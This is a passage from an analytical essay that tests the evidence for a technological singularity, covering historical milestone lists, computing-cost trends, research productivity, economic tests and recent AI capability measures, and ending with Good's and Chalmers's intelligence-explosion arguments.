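| Modern humans | 105,700 | 69,900 | 66% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 58% |
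| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The last column shows why the points form a straight line. Suppose an event happened T years ago and the gap before the next one was a fraction c of that time. The gap is then cT, and log(cT) = log T + log c. If c is the same throughout the list, the points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.

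Across the whole list, c is usually near one-half, but it ranges from 0.34 to 0.9. This scatter is hard to see on the chart because the vertical axis runs from 45 years to six billion, and on that scale a gap twice as long as the trend line predicts sits only slightly off the line.

Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. He also printed a version of the chart with an ordinary time axis, on which exponential acceleration would appear as a straight line. Instead, the points stay high for billions of years and fall sharply near the present. Korotayev recognised this shape as a hyperbola and found it odd that Kurzweil had missed it, since Kurzweil's own example of a mathematical singularity, y = 1/x, has the same shape.

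### Modis's two curves

Modis had compiled the list to find out how complexity has grown since the Big Bang. There is no agreed way to measure complexity, so Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, devised one. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all milestones are equally important, which gives

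change = constant ÷ years to the next milestone

By this definition, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap brought twenty times as much change as one followed by a 1,000-year gap. The thirteen lists contained 302 dated events. He sorted them into time intervals that grow longer further back in time, chose the intervals so that each contained one cluster of events, and took one milestone from each cluster.

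He fitted two curves to the change per milestone, plotted against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date. The exponential curve multiplies the change by 2.13 at each milestone, so each gap is the previous one divided by 2.13. The next gaps would last 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 25 years. A curve that is exponential in milestone number is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time, with a singularity in about 2025. The other curve, the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, peaks in about 1990 and then falls.

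Modis preferred the logistic curve to the exponential, partly because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30. But a level of 30 per cent is no reason to reject the exponential, because if that curve were correct, chance errors would produce a fit at least this poor about three times in ten. He also warned that his figures left out the errors from disputed dates and from assuming that the milestones were equally important. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that the same points can be interpreted as the first half of a logistic curve or as the approach to a singularity.

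His other reason was common sense. The exponential curve implied that people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that can ever take place. But the logistic curve also has strange consequences. He inferred from its symmetry that the universe is about halfway through its life, with some 15 billion years to go.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Kurzweil thus took a central piece of his evidence from someone who draws the opposite conclusion. In a reply to Kurzweil's book, Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gave these dates for the milestones that should follow the Internet and the human genome, which he places in 1995:

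| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |

His 2002 paper had put the logistic dates about five years later, apparently because he then counted from 2000 instead of 1995.

By 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. In a later update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that three exponential milestones had not appeared. He still expected the next milestone in about 2033 and thought it might be a cluster of advances in artificial intelligence, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

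Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the latest milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet, and expects the next in 2050–2052. If one dates the AI milestone to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it came about 27 years after the 1995 milestone. The exponential fit had predicted a gap of about 13 years and the logistic fit 38, so neither was accurate.

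The estimated date of the peak has also moved. In 2002 Modis thought change had been fastest in about 1990 and was already slowing. The 2025 paper puts the maximum "around our times", and Modis (2026) writes in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow. These estimates are weak evidence that the present is special, because they have kept the peak close to the present for a quarter of a century.

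These forecasts are hard to score because the method measures a milestone's importance only by its spacing from other milestones. A defender of the exponential fit could nominate the smartphone for 2009 and gene editing for 2015, and Modis could only answer that they don't seem important enough to him. He reports that an acquaintance told him to add Facebook to the list. But the exponential forecast of a new milestone every six days by 2022, and infinite change within a year after that, failed whichever milestones are counted.

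His logistic curves have also failed to predict Internet use. In 2012 he held that use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population, and that the share outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent in ten years. More than nine in ten American adults now use the Internet, as do most people in the rest of the world.

### Panov and Korotayev

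Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a similar list without knowing of Modis's work and presented it in November 2003. It begins with the origin of life and ends with the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Between them are what he called biospheric revolutions, such as the Cambrian explosion, the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the growth of cities. According to Korotayev, Panov found that each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Panov calculated that this series would end in 2004.

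Korotayev, who studies long-term history with mathematical models, fitted hyperbolas to both lists. He divided one year by each gap to get a rate, the number of milestones per year, and looked for the singularity date that gave the best fit. For the list that Kurzweil had taken from Modis, the result was

rate = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

Under this formula, each gap between milestones lasts slightly less than half of the time left until 2029, so milestones come about once a century around 1829 and once every thousand years around the year 29. Panov's list produced a nearly identical curve with a singularity in 2027. Each curve accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in its list.

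That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates span about eight powers of ten. A curve can miss many individual gaps by a third or more and still account for nearly all the variation. The dates are also less certain than the close fit suggests. Panov's list yields 2004 by his own method and 2027 by Korotayev's, and a similar calculation by Sergey Grinchenko in 2001 gave 1981.

Korotayev does not expect a singularity in the late 2020s. He takes the date as a sign that the old pattern of acceleration is about to end, and he thinks development will slow in the long run. He compares this to world population, which by his dating stopped following von Foerster's hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the curve's singularity date of 2026. He thinks development in general began to slow at about the same time. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* suggests that life after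 such a turning point might be less stressful for organisations and individuals, because technology would no longer change so fast.

Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin that, during human history, population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and the time between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. Korotayev concludes that the rate of development is proportional to the number of people. Kremer's argument that more people have more ideas would explain why.

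But this match would appear even if population growth and the milestones were unrelated. On a hyperbola, population doubles whenever the time left until the singularity halves. If the milestones also follow a hyperbola with nearly the same end date, the two factors must agree. The calculation therefore adds little to the two fits, and the record of early population is disputed.

The list alone does not show a slowdown. Korotayev infers one from population trends and from studies of economic growth and innovation. He is right that the curve cannot continue, because his formula implies about one milestone a year in late 2026, each on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

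### The view from 1500

Anyone can produce such a curve for any year, Y, by picking events that happened 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before it. The gaps between these events are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years, each half the age of the earlier event. The rate of events is therefore 2 ÷ (Y − year), which is Korotayev's formula with the numerator rounded slightly and the observer's own year in place of 2029.

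Real events serve just as well. A well-informed observer in 1500 could have drawn up this list:

| Event | Years before 1500 | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, c. 9500 BC | 11,000 | 6,300 | 57% |
| Writing, c. 3200 BC | 4,700 | 2,700 | 57% |
| Democracy in Athens, 508 BC | 2,007 | 983 | 49% |
| Fall of the Western Roman Empire, 476 | 1,024 | 612 | 60% |
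| University of Bologna, 1088 | 412 | 259 | 63% |
| Black Death in Europe, 1347 | 153 | 103 | 67% |
| Printing press in Europe, c. 1450 | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| Columbus reaches the Americas, 1492 | 8 | – | – |

The shares are much like those in Modis's list, and the points would fall near the same kind of line. If the observer had applied Korotayev's formula to the last gap, he would have expected a singularity in about 1536. I picked these events to make the point, but they are all well known.

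Korotayev notes that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated the date of a singularity from human history, getting 1921 by one method and 2025 by another.

The estimated date of the singularity depends almost entirely on the most recent entries in a list. Moving the date from 2029 to 1500 would change the expected gap after the domestication of fire, 325,000 years ago, by less than 0.2 per cent, far too little to detect. Modis had to add his own list because the others neglected the twentieth century, and each of his milestones from the last hundred years rests on a single entry. These recent milestones therefore depend more on one person's judgement than the older ones do.

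### Selection, detail and importance

Critics object that people choose which events to list, know recent history in more detail, and treat events of very different importance as equal. Modis's data contain examples of each problem.

Kurzweil's milestones after the age of the dinosaurs closely follow human ancestry, through the first primates, the first hominids and the split from chimpanzees. The pattern also depends on when a list starts. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) finds that cosmic evolution slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang, so a list of events in the early universe would show a slowdown instead of Kurzweil's acceleration.

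The time divisions an author uses to sort events also affect their spacing. On Sagan's calendar, one second represents roughly 500 years. His last eleven entries, from the first Egyptian dynasties to the present, are 400 or 500 years apart, so his list shows no acceleration over recorded history. Modis blamed the calendar format for this. But his own time intervals grew longer towards the past, and picking one milestone from each tends to produce gaps that shrink towards the present. He also observed that major events in the history of life came at a roughly constant rate from about 800 million to 20 million years ago.

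His assumption about importance gives the first orangutan the same weight as the origin of life. He calculates change from the gaps, so his finding that change has accelerated restates that the gaps on his list have shrunk. Independent evidence would require a measure of an event's importance that does not depend on what came next.

Modis later raised the most serious doubt himself. Playing devil's advocate, he asked whether there might be no large-scale acceleration at all. The further back people look, the fewer events stand out in collective memory. He thought this alone would be enough to explain his pattern, and he wondered whether anyone in a thousand years would still know what the Internet was.

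The main reply is that Modis and Panov, working independently, compiled lists of milestones that follow almost the same hyperbola. Korotayev admits that he seriously doubted these lists until he compared them. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources, while Panov worked in Moscow mostly from Russian ones, and their original reference lists had no item in common. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both timelines.

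This shows that neither author arranged his events to get the curve, and it largely rules out personal bias, but the objection about memory remains. Both men looked back from about the year 2000, knew more about recent centuries than about remote ones, and wanted a few dozen events to cover billions of years. If those conditions are enough to produce the curve, two such lists should agree on it even when they disagree about the events, which is what Korotayev found. The agreement among Modis's sources is weaker. He counted only twelve of the fifteen timelines as independent, and he had supplied the dates for Boyer's list himself.

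Comparing lists from different centuries would be a better test. A list from 1500 and a list from 2000 should give roughly the same date for the singularity if the acceleration is a fact about history, but the later list should give a later date if the acceleration comes from the way people look back. Adams's date of 1921 and Modis's moving peak suggest that the date does move, although Adams's other date, 2025, fits a fixed one, and these cases are too few to settle the question. Technology has certainly changed faster in the last two centuries than it did in the Stone Age, but establishing how much faster, and along what curve, requires quantities that don't depend on anyone's choice of events, such as the price of a computation.

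## Computing power and other measures of technical progress

Before Henry Adams calculated his dates of 1921 and 2025, he looked for a physical measure of progress. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, Adams (1904) settled on coal, because people in the nineteenth century commonly judged their progress by how much coal they produced. By his rough estimate, the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which amounts to a 64-fold increase. Better engines drew three or four times as much power from each ton, so the tonnage itself would have grown some sixteen to twenty-one times.

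Adams checked the rate against steamships. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. Only his sixty years of coal figures come close to being data, and he had much less to go on for earlier centuries. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, remarked that the exact period mattered little once one admitted the acceleration, and carried the same rate back to 1400 "to save trouble".

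From this he inferred that any American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power", and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. He ridiculed the economists who had expected growth to settle into a stationary state. But he also allowed that the human mind might behave like an explosive and soon return to equilibrium, or like a plant and reach its limits of growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that by 1909 he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

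Ten more doublings would have multiplied coal power by 1,024 between 1900 and 2000. World coal output grew about sixfold over the century, and energy use from all sources about tenfold. More efficient engines closed only a small part of the gap. A defender of Adams could say that he chose a technology that was about to level off, and that progress then moved elsewhere, above all to computing. Kurzweil turned this reply into a general law that when one technology levels off, progress moves to another.

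### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, observes that the products of one stage of technology help to build the next. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. They now design computers on other computers, which work out many of the details. Kurzweil argues that because each improvement makes the next one easier, technology becomes exponentially faster and cheaper.

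Kurzweil also argues that as a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate itself. As evidence, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

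No single technology can sustain this growth. In a set of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, Kurzweil (2020) describes how each one follows an S-curve. As the technology levels off, research money flows to possible successors, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. By about 1960, engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes further without losing the vacuum, but transistors already had a large market in portable radios. Transistors then replaced vacuum tubes in computers and began their own S-curve. Kurzweil counts five technologies in this sequence: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He calls the overall growth a "cascade of S curves".

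The 2001 essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V. Then

dW/dt = cW, so W = W₀e^(ct)

where c is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate n, and more spending produces more knowledge, the equation becomes

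dW/dt = ce^(nt)W, so W = W₀ exp[(c/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

The growth rate, ce^(nt), now rises exponentially, so this is the double exponential. (Kurzweil's printed final formula works out to an exponent proportional to t², which grows more slowly, but his assumptions lead to the double exponential given here.) Kurzweil assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries become harder, c falls over time, and the growth rate could stay constant or fall even while spending rises rapidly.

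The cascade also depends on how much each new technology improves on the last. If technologies arrive at equal intervals with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, the overall curve is exponential, but if the ceilings are 10, 20 and 30, it is roughly a straight line. When a technology levels off, a better one may not exist. Jet engines took over from propellers when propeller aircraft neared their top speed, but supersonic airliners failed commercially, and passengers today fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil answers that the law can be measured precisely in information technologies. That makes the evidence stronger for computing, but the extension to technology in general still rests on the milestone chart.

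### Twenty thousand years of progress

In both 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the year-2000 rate. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) puts the twentieth century's progress at about twenty such years. Both numbers follow from his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade, but their size depends on how one adds up the decades.

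Let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. Someone who uses the rate at the start of each decade gets 10 years of progress for 2000–2010, 20 for 2010–2020, 40 for the decade after, and so on. Someone who uses the rate at the end of each decade gets 20, 40, 80 and so on, exactly twice as much. If the rate instead rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,760

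| Method of summing | Twentieth century | Twenty-first century |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start of each decade | 10 years | 10,230 years |
| Rate rising smoothly | 14.4 years | 14,760 years |
| Rate at the end of each decade | 20 years | 20,460 years |

Kurzweil's figures match the bottom row, as does his remark that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 calendar years, since 20 + 40 + half of 80 makes 100. With a smoothly rising rate, it would take 30 years. His comparison between the two centuries is sounder, because the later one has 1,024 times as much progress as the earlier one whichever method one uses.

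The sum matters less than its inputs. Nobody has measured how much progress there was in 2000, and the doubling every decade is Kurzweil's estimate of how fast fundamental technical approaches replace one another. Like the milestone chart, that estimate depends on which changes count as fundamental. If the rate had doubled every twenty years instead, the smooth total for the century would be about 900 years.

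The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to one of his books, objects that Kurzweil's numbers soon become absurd. Kurzweil had written that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. Bess kept halving. The fifteenth number in the series, reached about 27 years after the start, is 0.00084 years. All the technological change of the twentieth century would then fit into roughly eight hours.

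Bess's series adds up to 28 years, so the growth it describes is hyperbolic and would reach infinity in 2028. But a rate that rises smoothly and doubles every decade produces a different series, in which successive blocks of twenty years of progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 calendar years. Kurzweil's figures of fourteen and seven years are close to the first two, and a reader might go on halving them, but under his stated law a block would not shrink to eight hours until about 2145. The objection therefore fails against the law as a forecast for this century, though it still counts against anyone who thinks the law could hold indefinitely.

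Bess compares technology to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles until the fuel runs out or the explosion blows it apart. Doubling reaches such a limit quickly, since a few kilograms of uranium contain around 10²⁵ atoms and 83 doublings would use them all. Kurzweil accepts that computing also has a limit, set by how much calculation matter and energy can support, but he doesn't expect it to constrain progress for a couple of centuries.

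### Computing per dollar

People who argue for the singularity often move from faster chips to faster progress in general without acknowledging the step. Their argument involves at least four quantities: how much computing a dollar buys, how much new knowledge researchers produce, how much people's lives change, and what machines can do. Any of these can speed up while another slows down.

Kurzweil's data describe computing per dollar. The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel. In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. The law counts components, so it does not directly measure a computer's speed or price. It was also partly a target. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) points out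 that the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it, so its success is weak evidence about technologies that have no such plan.

The evidence since 2001 goes against the double exponential. Kurzweil predicted that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of a human brain's capacity. The fastest consumer graphics card on sale that year, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost about $1,600, or roughly $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs some 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks, about a thirtieth of his forecast. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. In 2001, Kurzweil had put the doubling time at one year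 and expected it to shrink further.

Kurzweil thought that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would replace flat chips, with carbon nanotubes as a leading candidate. Manufacturers now stack some memory and processor layers, but they still build them from silicon integrated circuits, the fifth computing technology on his list.

A doubling every two and a half years still makes computing sixteen times cheaper each decade, and the singularity argument can work without a rising growth rate if exponential growth lasts long enough. In the comments on a 2005 review, one reader objected that anyone who grants a limit to this growth is only guessing where it lies. Tyler Emerson, who defended Kurzweil, responded by citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ operations per second, far beyond any current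 hardware. The reader called this highly speculative, but much better than arguing from a century of past growth. Growth would have to stop at Lloyd's limit, but practical obstacles such as heat, cost or the difficulty of manufacture could stop it much earlier.

### Research output

Besides coal, Adams used the number of people engaged in the pursuit of new forces, which he thought was the truest measure. He had seen it grow from hundreds at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. But the number of researchers is only an input, and whether knowledge accelerates also depends on how much each of them discovers.

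Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and a colleague (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured growth in computer chips by the density of transistors, which rose by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s onwards. Sustaining that rate took more than eighteen times as much research effort by 2014 as at the start, so research productivity fell by the same factor. The paper also found that research productivity had fallen in medicine and in work on crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. On average, research productivity halved every thirteen years, so the country had to double its research effort that often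 to keep growth constant.

Kurzweil's second feedback is that success draws in resources. He is right about this, and the chip industry is a very good example. In his model, the extra resources should have made growth faster and faster, but in the chip data they only kept it from slowing down.

Growth can stay exponential despite falling research productivity as long as research effort keeps rising, as in Davidson's model. This is the main reply to Bloom and colleagues, and Moore's law is an example of it. But sustaining the rise in effort eventually requires a growing population or machines that do research.

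In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, found that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873. He took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by world population. By 2005 the rate had dropped to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. American patents per person also declined after peaking in 1915.

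Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. About twelve times as many people were alive in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per head meant about 45 innovations a year instead of four. The total, which rose, is the better measure of how fast the world changes. The rate per head helps show whether each person contributes as many ideas as before, as Kremer's model of population and technology assumes. The findings of Huebner and of Bloom and colleagues both suggest that each person contributes fewer.

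Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Kurzweil's own milestone chart. Historians may not yet recognise which recent inventions will prove important, which would make innovation appear to decline. The futurist John Smart replied that more and more innovation happens inside machines and production systems, where people who compile such lists do not see it. He may be right, but this hidden innovation is not evidence of acceleration unless someone measures it. Bloom and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting transistors and harvests instead of inventions, which makes their evidence much stronger than Huebner's.

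### Change in people's lives

Nordmann judges progress by what it does for people, and thinks he has seen less of it than his grandmother did. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, radio, television, nuclear power, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in that time. Nordmann was born in 1956, and for the years up to 2008 he could list the information age and reproductive technologies such as the contraceptive pill. Men had walked on the moon "with little to come of it", and biotechnology and nanotechnology had not affected his life at all.

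He also questions the charts that show productivity rising steeply after 1750. Capitalism spread in the same period, and new markets and a finer division of labour raise output without new technology.

Readers of the article responded with their own examples of inventions. One meant to agree with Nordmann but ended up with a long list that included medical scanners, satellite navigation, container shipping, mobile phones and email. Another joked that the illustration showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Such lists cannot settle the matter, because each person decides how much weight to give a telephone compared with a website.

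Child mortality is a better test because it can be measured. In the United States, about 30 in every 1,000 children born in 1960 died before the age of five, compared with six or seven in recent years. This fall of nearly 80 per cent is proportionally as large as the one in Nordmann's grandmother's lifetime, but the earlier fall saved many more children per thousand because so many more had been dying. Progress has therefore been steady in ratios, the measure Kurzweil recommends, but has slowed in lives saved, and it has not accelerated by either measure.

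Kurzweil uses the Internet to illustrate why people overlook exponential growth. In the 1980s the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers in two years, and the public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, and everyone noticed. Because the growth rate was identical, the example shows how steady exponential growth can seem sudden, and why a lack of noticeable change is weak evidence that no major change is coming. But this reasoning applies only to technologies that are growing exponentially, and transport, housing and food have not been.

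In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, who blogged as John Q (2005), thought that technical change outside computing and communications had become very slow. Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from its American publisher, as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to arrive by steamship, yet he could download many other books in minutes.

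In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), Quiggin worked out that whether computing's rapid growth spreads to the rest of the economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price is P and the elasticity is ε, the quantity people buy is proportional to P^(−ε), and their total spending to P^(1 − ε).

Suppose the price of computation halves every two years, so that it falls about a thousandfold in twenty. With an elasticity of 0.8, spending on computation falls to a quarter of what it was, and the economy goes on much as before because everything else holds it back. With an elasticity of 1.2, spending quadruples, and with 1.5 it grows 32-fold. A growing share of the economy then improves as fast as computer chips do. Quiggin pointed to communications, where technical progress had jumped from 4 or 5 per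 cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990, at least for whatever people could send digitally. A few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts worthless.

Only an elasticity very close to 1 gives the familiar steady growth, which is why Quiggin called this a knife-edge. The condition is less strict than that term suggests, because with an elasticity of 1.1, spending on computation only doubles in twenty years, so a small sector could stay fairly small for decades. He also suggested why the elasticity might stay near 1. In weather forecasting and similar problems, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computation as the last, so exponentially cheaper computing produces only linear improvement.

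William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, turned the same idea into a set of tests. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he modelled an economy in which computers and software can replace other inputs, including labour, and asked what statisticians would see as it approached runaway growth. His main tests gave these results:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
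|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes |
| Wages grow ever faster | No |

Even the two positive results, if extrapolated, put a singularity about a century away. The spending test matters most because it addresses Quiggin's question. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products become so cheap that they usually take a smaller share of spending, and slow industries such as education and personal care come to account for most of it. The whole economy's growth then slows towards the rate of those industries.

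Nordhaus used data that end before the recent boom in AI, so his tests are better evidence about the information technology of the past half-century than about AI. But anyone can repeat them as new figures appear.

Quiggin (2026) republished his review with a new introduction on the AI boom. The price of AI computation is falling steeply and use is growing fast, and he asks whether use will grow fast enough to bring in the revenue data centre owners expect. He thinks AI could take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive. Otherwise it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely untouched, in which case most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. He finds the more limited outcome slightly more plausible at present, but says nobody can tell for sure.

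### Machine capability

In 2005 it was easy to argue that computers were becoming more capable much more slowly than their chips were improving. Readers of Quiggin's posts objected that there was no Moore's law for software. One, whose company had sold image-processing programs to printers for thirteen years, reported that the speed of the work doubled about once a decade instead of every two years, because memory and disks limited the processors. Another noted that computers had become thousands of times faster since the late 1980s but still could not take dictation from a stranger.

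Phones now take dictation from anyone, so that example no longer supports the sceptics. Nordmann's favourite example is also weaker now. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface in 2002 and 40 a minute in 2006, and he mocked the idea that the trend would reach the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but it was more accurate than he suggested.

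Two organisations now try to measure the general capability of AI systems over time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system has a 50 per cent success rate. It calls this the system's 50 per cent time horizon.

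| System | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at some 15 points a year. The pace has been roughly steady since then. This looks like a single increase in speed, whereas on a hyperbola the speed would keep increasing. But the shape of the curve does not mean much, because the index has no natural zero, so a score of 160 is not twice a score of 80, and its units have no fixed meaning outside the tests.

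METR's unit is easier to interpret. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent systems by up to a fifth. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which systems succeed 80 per cent of the time. The trend has clearly sped up since 2019, but these figures don't show whether it is still speeding up. If horizons doubled every four months, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to a working month in a little over a year.

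METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its present tasks include too few long ones, so it can no longer measure the best systems reliably. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite way of checking success, which much human work lacks, and a system that fails half the time may be of little use where mistakes have serious consequences. A system that succeeded more than half the time at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. METR's curve could therefore reach infinity at a finite date simply because machines had overtaken people on these tasks, without any infinite rate of technical progress.

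These measures are good evidence that machine capability has grown very fast for several years, and strong evidence against the view that AI has stalled. They are poor evidence for a law of history, because they cover less than a decade and mostly one family of technology, and the early phase of an S-curve looks just like this. The time horizon doubled about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview. Adams's trend doubled six times over sixty years and failed soon afterwards.

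Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about the future of AI disagree mainly about how technology changes over the long run, and less about the technology itself. If so, another year of rising scores will not resolve their disagreement. But the scores do bear on whether machines can do work, especially research, that used to require more people. This is a narrower question, which the records of population and output left open.

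## From faster progress to a break in history

Even if technical progress has accelerated and will go on accelerating, a break in history does not follow, because no point on an exponential curve is special. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in the next ten years, whether it now stands at one or at a billion. The "knee" where such a curve seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the chart. On a square chart covering twenty years of yearly doubling, the line reaches an angle of 45 degrees in year 16. On a square chart covering forty years, it reaches that angle in year 35, and the curve looks flat at year 16. A hyperbola does have a special date, but the historical records do not establish that technology as a whole follows a hyperbola.

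Forecasters who use a trend to date a break also face a conflict, because extending a curve to 2045 assumes that the old pattern holds until then, while a break is the end of that pattern. Yudkowsky raised this objection against people who extend Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman machines. The two forecasts are compatible only if the trend and the break concern different things. A cook who sees a pan of water warming by ten degrees a minute can predict when it will boil, but only because she already knows that water boils at 100 degrees. She could not infer the boiling point from thermometer readings up to 90 degrees.

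In the singularity argument, greater-than-human intelligence is the threshold, as the boiling point is for heated water. Vinge called the creation of such intelligence the precise cause of a change he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. The trend in computing only helps to estimate when it might be created. Proponents need a separate argument that the threshold exists and that something dramatic happens there.

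### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good gave that argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

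This argument has a gap, because a machine could outdo human designers without being able to design something better than itself, which an explosion requires. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes the gap for the first step. If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. As a better designer than people, it can improve on that, and so can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and to the one after.

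Chalmers calls machine intelligence of at least human level AI. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

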